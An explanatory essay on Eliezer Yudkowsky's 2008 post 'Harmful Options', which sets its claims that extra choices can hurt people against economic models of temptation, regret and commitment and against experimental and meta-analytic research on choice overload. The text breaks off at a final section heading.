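# Yudkowsky's "Harmful Options": why more choices can make people worse off

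## What "Harmful Options" argues

"Harmful Options" (2008), a short essay by the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that giving people more choices can leave them worse off, even when they choose well. Yudkowsky first published it on 25 December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and Robin Hanson had been writing since November 2006. In March 2009, according to the EA Forum, he founded the site LessWrong and used his old posts as its first material. He is now better known for his warnings about artificial intelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that building an AI far more capable than humans with anything like current methods would probably end in human extinction. "Harmful Options" belongs to a series about living in a future that goes well.

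"Harmful Options" belongs to a series Yudkowsky called Fun Theory. GreaterWrong's *Fun Theory* page describes the subject as how to design for fun in a future society, including whether people would ever run out of it. George Orwell and other critics had complained that authors seem unable to imagine a Utopia where anyone would want to live. Yudkowsky took this seriously because people who cannot picture a good future may not bother to work for one, and because opponents of longer lifespans liked to cite the prospect of endless boredom. He answered that a worthwhile life has many ingredients, including challenge, learning, love and pleasure, and that a designer who maximizes only one will lose the others. "Harmful Options" argues that more choices can make people worse off, even though freedom of choice may seem like an ingredient nobody could have too much of. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory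 Sequence* lists it after a post on people steering their own lives and before "Devil's Offers", which Yudkowsky published later on the same Christmas Day.

### Why a worse option ought to be harmless

Yudkowsky begins with *The Paradox of Choice*, a 2004 book by the psychologist Barry Schwartz about how more choices can make people less happy. He admits in his first sentence that he has read some of the research behind the book but not the book itself.

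Before discussing the psychology, Yudkowsky sets out the intuition that Schwartz's thesis contradicts, which is that more options should give a rational chooser more power and never leave them worse off. If someone is offered an alternative they know is worse than their current choice, they can keep their current choice and lose nothing. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about boxes that a predictor has filled in advance. An ideal rational agent who could at first take only one box should not regret gaining the right to take both. An agent that did regret it would be expecting its own reasoning to choose the worse option once it became available, which he calls "fighting your own ritual of cognition".

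Yudkowsky then writes that the intuition applies only to extremely idealized reasoners, or to reasoners in extremely idealized situations. An ideal rational agent evaluates every option correctly and without effort. A bounded agent has limited time, computing power or knowledge, and evaluating each option takes effort, even if the agent rejects it. That effort alone can leave a bounded agent worse off with strictly more options.

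Yudkowsky points out that anyone could write an invincible chess program in one line of Python if the program's only legal move were the winning one. An ordinary chess program uses nearly all its computation to sort good moves from bad, which is unnecessary when there is only one legal move. If there were thirty legal moves, including the winning one, the program would have to find the winning move among them.

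Yudkowsky only briefly discusses the extra computation that more options require, which he thinks is too "pure and innocent" to be what Schwartz had in mind. As he turns from bounded agents to human beings, he breaks off mid-sentence to ask whether the reader would like to finish the post or watch a surprising video instead. The link led to a Rick Astley song, the standard internet prank of the period. The offer illustrates his point, since a reader who wanted only to read the post now has to choose. One commenter reported reading on out of laziness but planning to return to the link later.

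### Desserts, cars and cookies

Yudkowsky believes Schwartz is mainly describing the harm that humans suffer from mutually exclusive options, where picking one means giving up the rest. He explains this harm by loss aversion. He says that in various experiments, people weigh a loss between 2 and 2.5 times as heavily as a gain of the same size, and he wonders in an aside whether this ratio makes up for their habitual overconfidence.

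Yudkowsky then gives the example of a diner choosing one dessert from a menu. With two desserts on the menu, the diner passes up one; with fourteen, the diner passes up thirteen. The diner enjoys only one dessert either way, and people feel losses more than gains, so Yudkowsky concludes that the diner is likely to be happier with the short menu. This argument counts a dessert passed up as a loss, although the diner never had it. He adds that when he orders dessert at all, he orders quickly and puts the menu away to avoid seeing the other items.

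A different mechanism operates when the options have what Yudkowsky calls incommensurable attributes, qualities that no common scale can compare. His example is a luxury car that would have looked splendid next to a Crown Victoria, a plain Ford sedan. Among more cars, it is slower than the Ferrari, more expensive than the Saab 9-5, less fuel-efficient than the Prius and not quite as handsome as the Mustang. A rival doesn't have to be better overall to make the car less satisfying to own, because the buyer compares the car with each rival in turn and notices every attribute on which it falls short.

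Yudkowsky says some choices do harm more directly, because making them is painful or tiring. He describes an experiment in which people who refused an offered cookie did worse on later tests of mental performance than people who ate the cookie or were never offered one. He attributes this to resisting temptation, which he says uses up mental energy, an idea psychologists call ego depletion. He cites the study from memory ("IIRC") and doesn't name the researchers or give any numbers.

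He also mentions the trolley problems of moral philosophy, such as the one in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a very fat person onto the tracks to stop it. Someone who must pick between two unacceptable evils is harmed by having to choose, however good the decision. As an example, he refers the reader to *Sophie's Choice*, William Styron's novel about a mother whom a Nazi doctor forces to choose which of her children will live.

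### The corridor and the Devil

So far, the chooser has at least had to weigh the alternatives. Yudkowsky next claims that an option can do harm even when nobody takes it or seriously considers it, and he supports this with two thought experiments.

"Harmful Options" builds on *High Challenge* (2008), a post Yudkowsky published six days earlier, in which he follows a common prediction about technology to its conclusion. Machines do all the work, so people play computer games to avoid boredom. The games require effort, so programmers write software that takes over whenever a player gets stuck. But having one programmer make the game harder and another make it easier is wasteful. It is more efficient to make the game easy from the start, and the final version is a screen that reads "YOU WIN" forever.

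Yudkowsky objects that an offer to do someone's work for them doesn't always help, because some activities have value only if the challenge and the effort are both real. A runner wants a real chance of losing, and wants to win by skill and willpower, not by pressing a button. Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals where the result is what counts. If someone has spent twenty years looking for a cancer cure and an alien superintelligence offers them one for thirty dollars, they should take it.

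"Harmful Options" extends this to offers that the person turns down. Imagine a computer game with a long, difficult path to the goal of each level. The designers have also built in side corridors that bypass every enemy and lead straight to the goal. A corridor gives the player all the items and experience points they could have earned the hard way, so they lose nothing in the game by taking it. It is also always visible. Now suppose the player refuses to use it, knowing that it would deprive them of the experience they paid for. Yudkowsky asks whether the game would not still be less fun, when the player knows, with every shot and every decision, that there was an easier path.

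Readers later gave examples from commercial games. One cited *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, where a player can get around almost every obstacle through the ventilation system, and said that this undermines the game's other well-designed systems without interfering with them. Another found *Skyrim* more satisfying overall on its harder settings, but was tempted after every difficult battle to turn the difficulty down a step or two.

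The second thought experiment moves the offers from a game to a person's whole life. Yudkowsky imagines a Devil who follows someone around and makes them miserable solely by offering options they never take. In the usual story of a deal with the Devil, people are ruined by accepting. This Devil must be able to grant wishes, so that the offers are genuine, but never has to grant one. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether anyone has written this story.

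### Choices that people will get wrong

Yudkowsky waits until near the end to ask what happens if the person takes the worse option. He first says he is not suggesting that it is always a good idea for human governments to prohibit temptations. He then gives two reasons to expect bad choices. The first is research on heuristics and biases (mental shortcuts and the errors they cause), which includes many stupid choices that experimenters can reproduce at will. The second is akrasia, or weakness of will, in which a person knows the better course but takes the worse one.

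If such mistakes are reproducible, a sufficiently capable observer could foresee them. Yudkowsky describes an agent so far above us that it sees humans as flawed algorithms, and predicting their errors is "not a matter of second-guessing but second-knowing". He asks whether it is benevolent for such an agent to offer people choices they are certain to get wrong. He rejects taking away every choice, because that would reduce a life to *Progress Quest*, a parody of role-playing games that plays itself while its owner watches. He then asks whether we are wise enough to know when we should choose for ourselves. The post ends in an ellipsis after suggesting that even handing people that decision may already do the harm, even if they decide correctly.

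"Harmful Options" ends with questions rather than a policy. In the comments, a reader asked who should be trusted to remove people's choices. Yudkowsky replied that the problem would be simple if people could always reliably say when they should be trusted. Since they cannot, he said, the doubt applies to every level of the question and to everyone discussing it. He called this a starting observation and said he was not going anywhere in particular with it.

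### Three claims, and the seventeenth law

"Harmful Options" makes three claims that could be true or false independently. Yudkowsky does not separate them, and some of his examples support more than one.

One claim in "Harmful Options" is that having many options does harm. In the examples of the chess program, the desserts and the luxury car, the harm grows as options are added, and having fewer would reduce it.

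The claim that untaken options hurt does not depend on how many options there are. The corridor and the cookie are each a single extra option, and each does harm by being present, even if the person refuses it with perfect judgment every time. The results of an experiment comparing long menus with short ones would therefore not affect the corridor example.

Finally, "Harmful Options" argues that people will predictably choose some options wrongly. The harm here comes from taking the option, so a person who always chose well would avoid it. The corridor's player and the Devil's victim, by contrast, are harmed even if they choose well.

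All three reappear in Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (26 January 2009), published a month later, which condenses the series into advice for authors and futurists who want to imagine a world worth living in. In the seventeenth law, which restates "Harmful Options", Yudkowsky writes that offering people more options does not always help them. When choices differ along many dimensions and a person can take only one, the person tends to dwell on the options not chosen. A way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who diligently refuses to take it. Humans also predictably make certain kinds of mistakes.

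The law leaves out the computing costs, the cookie, the trolley and the Devil. It adds the qualification that extra options are especially doubtful when they are things people could not do for themselves. The post ended with a question, but in the law Yudkowsky more firmly tells the designer of a Utopia not to assume that more choice is an improvement because "people can always just say no". He writes that this sounds reassuring to someone reading about the place but might not be much fun to live with.

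In both the post and the law, other people matter only as the source of offers. Yudkowsky does not consider how an extra option might hurt someone by changing what others do, although economists had studied such cases for decades. The post does not mention bargaining, commitment (giving up an option in advance, often to change how others behave), or Thomas Schelling, who analyzed how negotiators can gain by limiting their own options.

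## When theory says an extra option can hurt

Yudkowsky's starting intuition, that a person can always turn down a worse offer, is standard in economics. Irons and Hepburn write in *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice* (2007) that economists tend to accept that more choice cannot make people worse off. The philosopher John Rawls relied on the same idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it, and argued that they would prefer more liberty to less, since nobody has to use it.

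The argument has a short proof. Let u(x) be how good option x is for a person, and let A be their menu of options. If the person takes the best option available, the menu is worth V(A) = max u(x), the highest value on it. A longer menu that still contains everything in A must have a best option at least as good. For example, if a menu contains options worth 3 and 7, adding one worth 5 leaves its value at 7, and adding one worth 9 raises it to 9.

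The proof is valid, but the formula assumes that the person judges every option correctly without spending time or effort, that their welfare depends only on what they end up choosing, and that nobody else behaves differently because of which options the person has. An extra option can do harm when any one of these assumptions fails.

### Doors, dishes and the cost of judging

A commenter on *Harmful Options* objected that Yudkowsky had made the problem sound like one of wasted computing time. The commenter used the old story of a prisoner who must open one of two doors without knowing which hides a lady and which a tiger. Adding a third door with another tiger behind it lowers the prisoner's chance of finding the lady from one half to one third, even if thinking takes no time or effort.

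The example works only if the prisoner cannot tell which door is new. If the jailer adds a third door in plain sight and the prisoner knows it hides a tiger, the prisoner can ignore it and still has an even chance. Shuffling the doors removes the option of choosing between the original two. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the best-known attack on the general principle, "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982), set such cases aside as too easy. According to Annegarn's *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, Dworkin excluded situations where extra choices simply lower the odds of success, as when more horses enter a race on which someone has to bet.

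Ordinary menus fall between the visible door and the shuffled ones, because people know a little about their options. Another commenter described ordering last in restaurants and copying another diner's order. Picking one dish from 64 takes six bits of information (six yes-or-no answers), while picking one of four companions' orders takes two. The commenter doubted that most people know their own tastes well enough to give six reliable answers. A third commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's prank link would have worked on an ideal rational agent too, because the offer looked better than it was.

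An extra option can leave someone worse off even if they judge it correctly, because judging takes effort. If the effort of working out that the option worth 5 is worse than the one worth 7 amounts to a loss of 1, the person ends up with 6. Salgado (2006), in *Choosing to Have Less Choice*, distinguishes two reasons why someone might want a shorter menu. Thinking may take more effort as the number of options grows, and a short menu may itself carry information, as when someone knowledgeable has already removed the bad items. A bounded agent could avoid the effort by refusing to look at anything new, but would then miss the option worth 9.

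### Salad, cake and regret

In theory, an extra option can also hurt someone who judges everything correctly and without effort, if options affect them even when they choose something else. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) modelled someone who plans lunch in the morning. She prefers a vegetarian dish but knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger, so she may choose a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers.

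Their model gives each option two numbers. Its considered value, u, is how the person ranks it when she can commit to it in advance. Its temptation, v, is how strongly it attracts her at the moment of choice. A menu is then worth:

U = max(u + v) − max(v)

Each maximum covers every item on the menu. At lunchtime the person picks the item with the highest u + v, a compromise between her judgment and her craving. The formula then subtracts the v of the most tempting item. If she picks that item, its v cancels out and she gets its considered value. If she resists it, she gets the considered value of what she chose, minus the difference between the two items' v. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret this difference as the cost of self-control.

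For example, let a salad have u = 10 and v = 2, and a cake u = 4 and v = 6.

| Menu | She eats | max(u + v) | max(v) | Menu is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Cake only | Cake | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Salad and a more tempting cake (v = 9) | Cake | 13 | 9 | 4 |

Adding the cake lowers the menu's value from 10 to 6, although she eats the salad either way, because resisting the cake makes her worse off by 4. If the cake's temptation rises above 8, she gives in, and the menu is worth only as much as the cake. Yudkowsky's claims about untaken options and predictable mistakes can therefore describe the same person at different levels of temptation.

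The model also limits how much harm an extra option can do. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that combining two menus never produces one that is worse than both. Someone who refuses an offer therefore cannot be worse off than if they had been forced to accept it. Only the most tempting item matters, so Yudkowsky's Devil could not make his victim more miserable by adding less tempting offers. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might add up as a menu grows, but they exclude this to keep the model close to the standard one. *Uphill self-control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2010) extends the model so that each further unit of temptation is harder to resist than the last.

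Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences all day and is unambiguously better off without the cake. Economists had previously modeled a tempted person, in most cases, as two selves with different preferences, such as a morning planner and a lunchtime eater. In those models, removing the cake helps one self at the expense of the other, so economists can't say without qualification that the person gains.

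Regret can have a similar effect. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) describes a diner who must order before she knows which dish she will enjoy. In one mood, beef is worth 4 to her and chicken 1. In the other, beef is worth 2 and chicken 4. The moods are equally likely, so beef is worth 3 on average and chicken 2.5. If the restaurant serves both, she orders beef, and half the time she discovers that chicken would have been better by 2. If each unit of that shortfall causes her K units of regret, her average regret is K. A restaurant serving only beef is worth 3 to her, and one serving both is worth 3 − K.

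Regret doesn't change her order, because the dish with the highest expected value also has the lowest expected regret. The harm affects only her choice of restaurant, so someone who watched only what she ate would see no sign of it. The same chicken would help her if she could learn her mood before ordering, because she would then always get a dish worth 4.

Neither model supports Yudkowsky's claim that passing up thirteen desserts hurts more than passing up one. Sarver's diner compares her dish only with the best alternative, so a longer menu hurts her more only if it makes a better alternative more likely. But when Irons and Hepburn add regret to models of people searching through options, they find that past a certain threshold, people who feel regret do worse as the number of options grows. In Buturak and Evren's model (*Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, 2017), regret can also change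 what people choose. They assume that nobody expects to regret taking the default, which explains why people might choose it more often from a larger set.

### The clerk with the key

People without cravings, regrets or limits on their thinking can still lose from an extra option if somebody else reacts to it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, showed how this happens in negotiation. A house might be worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller might know this but be willing to accept $16,000. The buyer can announce a limit of $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe it. If the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, any higher price would cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

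The buyer gains by making one of their own options worse. Schelling wrote that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Much later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he had thought of this as the idea of commitment and had seen it at work repeatedly while negotiating foreign aid under the Marshall Plan.

His shorter examples include the time locks on bank vaults and the signs on some trucks stating that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock. In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman (1992) credits Dworkin with a similar case about a convenience store's night cashier who would rather not be able to open the safe.

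Invented numbers can illustrate the cashier's problem. Suppose the safe holds 100, which the cashier would have to repay if it were stolen, and an injury would be as bad for the cashier as losing 1,000. If the cashier cannot open the safe and a robber knows it, the robber has nothing to gain and stays away, so the cashier loses nothing. Now suppose the manager gives the cashier a key. If a robber threatens violence, the cashier will hand over the 100 rather than be injured. The robber can work this out in advance, so he comes, and the cashier loses 100.

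Opening the safe was the right choice once the robber had arrived, but the clerk is still worse off for having the key. Being able to refuse to use it doesn't help, because refusing can't undo the robber's decision to come, which he made before the clerk had anything to decide.

None of Yudkowsky's examples works this way. The clerk accepts, is right to accept, and loses anyway.

But removing an option isn't always an advantage in dealing with other people. Schelling says that binding oneself needlessly gives up flexibility unless the other side can see and understand the commitment. If the buyer and the seller bind themselves to incompatible prices at the same time, there is no sale. A LessWrong post, *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?*, looks at games between two players, Abdullah and Benjamin. Losing an option helps Abdullah most when both players have many, for instance six each.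 It usually doesn't help him when Benjamin has few. Removing one of Abdullah's options is much more likely to help Benjamin than Abdullah. A commenter warned that the results seem to depend heavily on which games one includes.

### When declining becomes a choice

A robber wants the clerk's money, but other people can make an option harmful just by expecting things of whoever has it. Dworkin's article is mainly about such cases. He used one to answer Rawls, and Green's university course notes, *Dworkin on choice* (2012), summarise it. A person may decline to use a new liberty, but everyone else gets it too, and the person may object to how they use it.

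Annegarn sets out the rest of Dworkin's argument to ask whether parents would benefit from being able to enhance their children's genes. Once people can choose an outcome, others can hold them responsible for it. As Dworkin writes, "my failure to choose now counts against me". Others may also pressure them. For example, if parents can control the sex of their child, relatives who want a boy can press them to have one.

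A new option can also change the old ones. Dworkin's example is divorce. Where the law forbids it, couples marry on the understanding that marriage is permanent, which affects how they treat each other. Legal divorce alters that understanding even for couples who never divorce. Likewise, if the law lets people work on the Sabbath, an observant person can still rest but can no longer count on everyone else resting.

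Yudkowsky's game corridor fits Dworkin's account better than it fits the temptation model. A player who feels no urge to take the corridor needs no self-control to refuse it, so Gul and Pesendorfer's formula predicts no harm. Dworkin's account allows for harm even then, because finishing a level that has no easy way through is a different experience from finishing it while declining one. The original proof doesn't apply here, because the longer menu no longer contains everything on the shorter one. For the same reason, someone who suspects that an offer will change what it is like to say no cannot rely on the proof to rule out harm.

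Velleman gives the simpler example of a dinner invitation. Someone who hasn't been invited is absent by default. Once invited, they can attend or refuse, but they can no longer stay away without refusing. They may prefer attending to refusing and still wish they had not been invited. Asking whether they would like an invitation usually puts them in the same awkward position. Velleman concludes that avoiding harm sometimes requires withholding an option without consulting the person. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry sixteen years later, at the end of "Harmful Options".

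Velleman's main subject is euthanasia. He argues that a legal right to it would harm some patients, even assuming that patients are infallible and only those who would benefit from dying would ask to die. People normally treat a patient's survival as a given. If the patient could choose to die at any time, others might come to see survival as the patient's own decision and expect reasons for it. Someone who is ill and dependent may struggle to give reasons that others accept, and may fear losing their respect and company, which could be most of what makes life worthwhile. Such a patient might rationally choose death, although they would have been best off without the option.

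In a later version of *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman compares this to legalising duels in a society obsessed with honour. A man loses no honour by staying at home when duelling is illegal, but once it is legal, staying at home looks like cowardice, which gives him a new reason to fight. Velleman denies that his argument is paternalistic, since he doesn't claim that patients would choose badly. He wants to avoid the harm that the offer itself could do them.

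The argument depends on the empirical premise that friends and relatives would start to see survival as something the patient has to justify. It also has to be weighed against the harm to patients who want the option and don't get it. Velleman accepts that some people are morally entitled to help in dying, and says in the 1992 paper that he is very far from an overall verdict. He suggests there that the law might permit doctors to provide euthanasia without giving patients a right to demand it.

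### Newcomb's Problem and the clerk who refuses

Yudkowsky had already considered Newcomb's Problem, in which someone reacts to what a chooser will do. In the problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. Box A visibly contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the chooser to take only box B, and nothing if the predictor expected them to take both. Some philosophers recommend taking both, because the predictor has already filled the boxes and box A adds $1,000 either way. Others recommend taking only box B, because those who do almost always get $1,000,000.

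At first, the rules allow Yudkowsky's agent to take only box B, so the predictor puts the million inside. Suppose the rules then change to allow taking both boxes, and the predictor foresees this. An agent who would take both now finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000, so the extra option has cost them $999,000. An agent who would still take only box B gets the million as before. Yudkowsky therefore blames any regret on the agent's reasoning. Defenders of taking both boxes would instead blame the predictor for rewarding people who turn down $1,000.

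By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the clerk's regret about the key might also be a sign of bad reasoning, since the robber comes only because he expects the clerk to open the safe. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a theory that could support this reply. Under it, an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best results, given that anyone who predicts the agent accurately must in some way be modelling that procedure. An agent who follows the theory takes only box B in Newcomb's Problem, and a clerk who follows it might always refuse to open the safe. A robber who foresaw the refusal would stay away, so the clerk would lose nothing and the key would do no harm.

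The reply works if the robber can predict what the clerk will do and cares only about the money. If his predictions are unreliable, he may come anyway and injure the clerk for refusing. If the chance of this is p, a clerk who refuses loses 1,000 × p on average, compared with 100 for handing over the money, so refusing is the better policy only if p is below 10 percent. Even at 5 percent, a clerk who refuses loses 50 on average, while a clerk who visibly has no key loses nothing.

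A robber who cannot tell clerks apart has to go by how clerks in general behave. If each attempt takes effort and risk worth 20 to him, and he gets 100 from every clerk who gives in, robbery is profitable whenever more than one clerk in five would open the safe. Even a clerk determined to refuse then becomes a target because of the others. A policy of refusing also cannot deter a robber who has decided to come whatever he expects the clerk to do. In that case, functional decision theory would recommend handing over the money, which leaves the clerk 100 worse off than without the key.

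Schelling had considered this defence in 1956. He thought genuine obstinacy might be the best protection against a threat, because it is more convincing than pretence, but he added that the defender should show it before the other side commits to the threat. If the obstinacy fails to convince and the threat goes ahead, both sides lose. It is hard for a clerk to prove to a stranger outside the store that they would rather be injured than open the safe, whereas a time lock with a sign on the door is much easier to believe.

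## What experiments and surveys show

Economists can describe how an extra option might hurt someone without knowing how often it does. Psychologists have mostly looked for the harm by giving some people a few options and others many. In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper displayed either 6 or 24 exotic jams on a tasting table in an upscale California grocery store.

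Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues report in *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (2024) that 60 percent of passers-by stopped at a display of 24 jams and 40 percent at a display of 6. Everyone who stopped received a coupon for a dollar off a jar. Of those who stopped, 3 percent bought a jar at the larger display and 30 percent at the smaller one. That works out to about two buyers per 100 passers-by at the larger display and twelve at the smaller one.

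Iyengar and Lepper also asked people to choose a chocolate from a set of 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more, but found it harder and more frustrating. They were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked, rating it 5.5 on a seven-point scale, against 6.3 in the other group. When the researchers offered a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, 12 percent of those who had seen 30 chocolates accepted it, compared with 48 percent of those who had seen 6.

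### An average close to zero

Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes failed attempts with jams, chocolates and jelly beans. Scheibehenne ran the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket with 504 participants, about twice the original's 249, and the number of jams made almost no difference.

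The three authors then pooled every experiment they could find, published or not, in which researchers had randomly assigned people to smaller or larger sets. This gave them 63 comparisons with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. For each comparison they calculated an effect size d, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. A positive d meant that people with the larger set were, for example, less satisfied or less likely to choose anything. The original jam study had a d of 0.77. The average across all 63 comparisons was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

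The number of options may still matter in some settings, even though its average effect is near zero. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If these effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, a larger set would do noticeable harm (d above 0.2) in about 30 percent of settings and similar good in about 26 percent. But much of the variation came from a few extreme studies. When they dropped the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed near zero, and the share of variation not explained by chance fell from 68 percent to 22 percent.

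Reported overload was also higher in published experiments than in unpublished ones, by about 0.27 on the same scale, and lower in newer experiments than in older ones. Both patterns would appear if journals had at first favored surprising results.

### When long menus do harm

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analyzed 99 observations covering 7,202 people and found more support for choice overload. They found that overload is more likely when the set of options is complex, choosing is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to choose with little effort. After accounting for such conditions, they found a significant overall effect.

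The two analyses conflict less than they appear to, because several experiments in the earlier collection compared an easier version of a choice with a harder one. The two versions often had effects with opposite signs, which partly cancel out in an average.

| Options (small and large set) | Easier version | d | Harder version | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates (4 and 16) | Clear preferences beforehand | −0.36 | No clear preferences | 0.72 |
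| Pencils (6 and 30) | One attribute described | −0.12 | Six attributes | 0.81 |
| MP3 players (6 and 30) | Four attributes | −0.28 | Nine attributes | 0.54 |
| Chocolates (6 and 30) | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

The samples were small, with only 21 people in each version of the time-pressure experiment, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But in all four experiments the larger set did more harm in the harder version.

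The results for pencils and MP3 players support Yudkowsky's example of the luxury car. Misuraca and colleagues suggest that the more attributes options have, the more likely each option is to be worse than another in at least one respect. However, Yudkowsky's cars all have famous names, which complicates the comparison. In a mobile phone experiment that Misuraca and colleagues describe, choosing among 24 phones instead of 6 caused overload only when the researchers left out the brands.

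Overload may also be less common in ordinary life than in the laboratory. Researchers often use exotic jams or unfamiliar chocolates so that participants can't fall back on an old favorite. Most shoppers can buy a favorite without comparing it with the alternatives. They can also take the first product that seems good enough, or rule out most of the shelf on price alone.

### Too few options

Shops usually seem to gain from offering more products. Sethuraman, Gázquez-Abad and Martínez-López (2022), in *The effect of retail assortment size on perceptions, choice, and sales*, combined 177 studies published between 1970 and 2021. They counted outcomes such as satisfaction, sales and profits as benefits, and such outcomes as difficulty and avoided choices as drawbacks. On average, a 1 percent increase in the number of products brought a net benefit of 0.082 percent. At that rate, doubling the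 range would add about 6 percent. Because this measure includes the shop's profits, it doesn't show how much of the benefit goes to the shopper.

Researchers asked 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States whether they had more or less choice than they wanted when making six kinds of choice. In most cases, having too little choice (choice deprivation) was more common than having too much (choice overload). The United States was the only country where people commonly reported overload. Deprivation was also more strongly linked to dissatisfaction. The survey can't establish that deprivation causes dissatisfaction, since people who dislike what they chose may wish for more options as a result. But it suggests that American experiments are a poor guide to how most people experience choice.

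In a Hong Kong experiment reported in *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025) offered 652 people 1, 4 or 16 short mental health exercises, such as mindful breathing or writing a self-compassionate letter. Participants could also decline them all. About 25 percent chose an exercise when offered one, 51 percent when offered four and 56 percent when offered sixteen. The difference between four and sixteen was not statistically significant.

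The researchers picked the single exercise at random, so people with four options had a better chance of finding one they liked, which is the ordinary economic reason for wanting more choice. Among those who chose an exercise, the number on offer made no significant difference to how satisfied they were with it or how much better they felt afterwards. Yeung and colleagues had expected the most anxious participants to do worse with sixteen options, but found tentative evidence that they did better. Sixteen options is fairly few by the standards of this research, and the experiment did not test what would happen with thirty or more.

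### Anxious and confused, but worse off?

A commenter on *Harmful Options* made a more basic objection, that being anxious and confused is not the same as being worse off overall. He attributed it to the philosopher David Schmidtz, who he said had persuaded Schwartz to admit the point. This account is second-hand, but the distinction applies to most of the experiments.

The jam study measured purchases. A shopper who left without jam may have felt overwhelmed, been happy to save the money, or planned to come back later. Retirement saving is a more serious test because failing to choose can be costly. Iyengar and her colleagues analyzed the decisions of 800,000 employees whose pension plans offered between 2 and 59 funds. Misuraca and colleagues report that participation was highest in plans with fewer than ten funds and lowest in those with 59. But nobody assigned employees to these plans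 at random, so companies with long lists of funds may have differed in other ways.

Asking people how satisfied they are comes closer to measuring welfare, but Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that people may be rating the thing they chose, the process of choosing it or the whole experience. In the chocolate experiment, people with more options found choosing more enjoyable but liked their chocolate less, so it is unclear whether they were worse off overall.

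In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had participants rate film posters and then choose from sets of 6 to 24 while the researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity. With larger sets, participants took longer and looked at a smaller fraction of the posters. On average, the posters they chose also fell further short of the one they had rated highest in the set. This fits Yudkowsky's point that evaluating options takes a bounded agent effort.

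Falling further short of the best option isn't necessarily a harm, though. Someone who picks a poster they rated 8 from a large set, when the best was a 10, still does better than someone who picks the best poster from a small set, if that poster is only a 7. Satisfaction did not change significantly with the number of posters. Enjoyment and regret did vary, but Seo and colleagues saw no consistent trend toward overload. Their two experiments had only 17 and 28 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

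### Fourteen desserts

Yudkowsky's dessert argument becomes implausible if it is taken literally. Suppose that a dessert is worth 1 to the diner, and that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain, the middle of the range he gives. If every dessert the diner passes up counts as a full loss, choosing one from a menu of n equally good desserts is worth:

1 − 2.25 × (n − 1)

Under this formula, a menu of one dessert is worth 1, a menu of two is worth −1.25 and a menu of fourteen is worth −28.25, so the diner would be better off with no desserts to choose from than with two. Giving losses and gains equal weight doesn't fix this, because two desserts would still be worth nothing and fourteen would be worth −12. The formula is wrong to count desserts the diner never had as losses. In the Hong Kong experiment, people were more satisfied with their decision when they had sixteen options than when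 they had one, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

Yudkowsky may have meant only that passing up a dessert feels a little like losing it. If so, a longer menu is better when its best dessert adds more enjoyment than the extra untaken desserts take away. For example, if each untaken dessert counts as 1 percent of a full loss, the diner's losses are about 0.29 with a menu of fourteen and 0.02 with a menu of two. The longer menu is then better if the diner's favorite on it is more than 27 percent more enjoyable than the favorite on the shorter one.

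Scheibehenne and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment that counts against even this weaker version. People who chose from more options were more satisfied with what they picked, especially if they had at first found the options about equally attractive. The researchers' explanation was that people come to value their choice more and the rejected options less after choosing. In one of the pooled experiments, 40 people chose a real sundae from a menu of 12 or 72. Satisfaction differed by only 0.02 standard deviations, although such a small sample could have missed even a moderate effect.

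The quality of the rejected options may matter more than their number. Misuraca and colleagues report that adding attractive options reduced satisfaction, while adding unattractive ones increased it. A commenter on *Harmful Options* similarly wrote that they often enjoyed a choice most when it offered many options and the majority were bad.

In one of the film poster experiments, people reported more regret when choosing among posters they had rated highly than among posters they had rated poorly (5.7 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale). But they were also more satisfied (5.5 against 4.0), perhaps because they ended up with a poster they liked more. This suggests that passing up good options can cause regret without making the overall experience worse. The result also fits Sarver's model, in which only the best alternative matters.

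### Radishes instead of cookies

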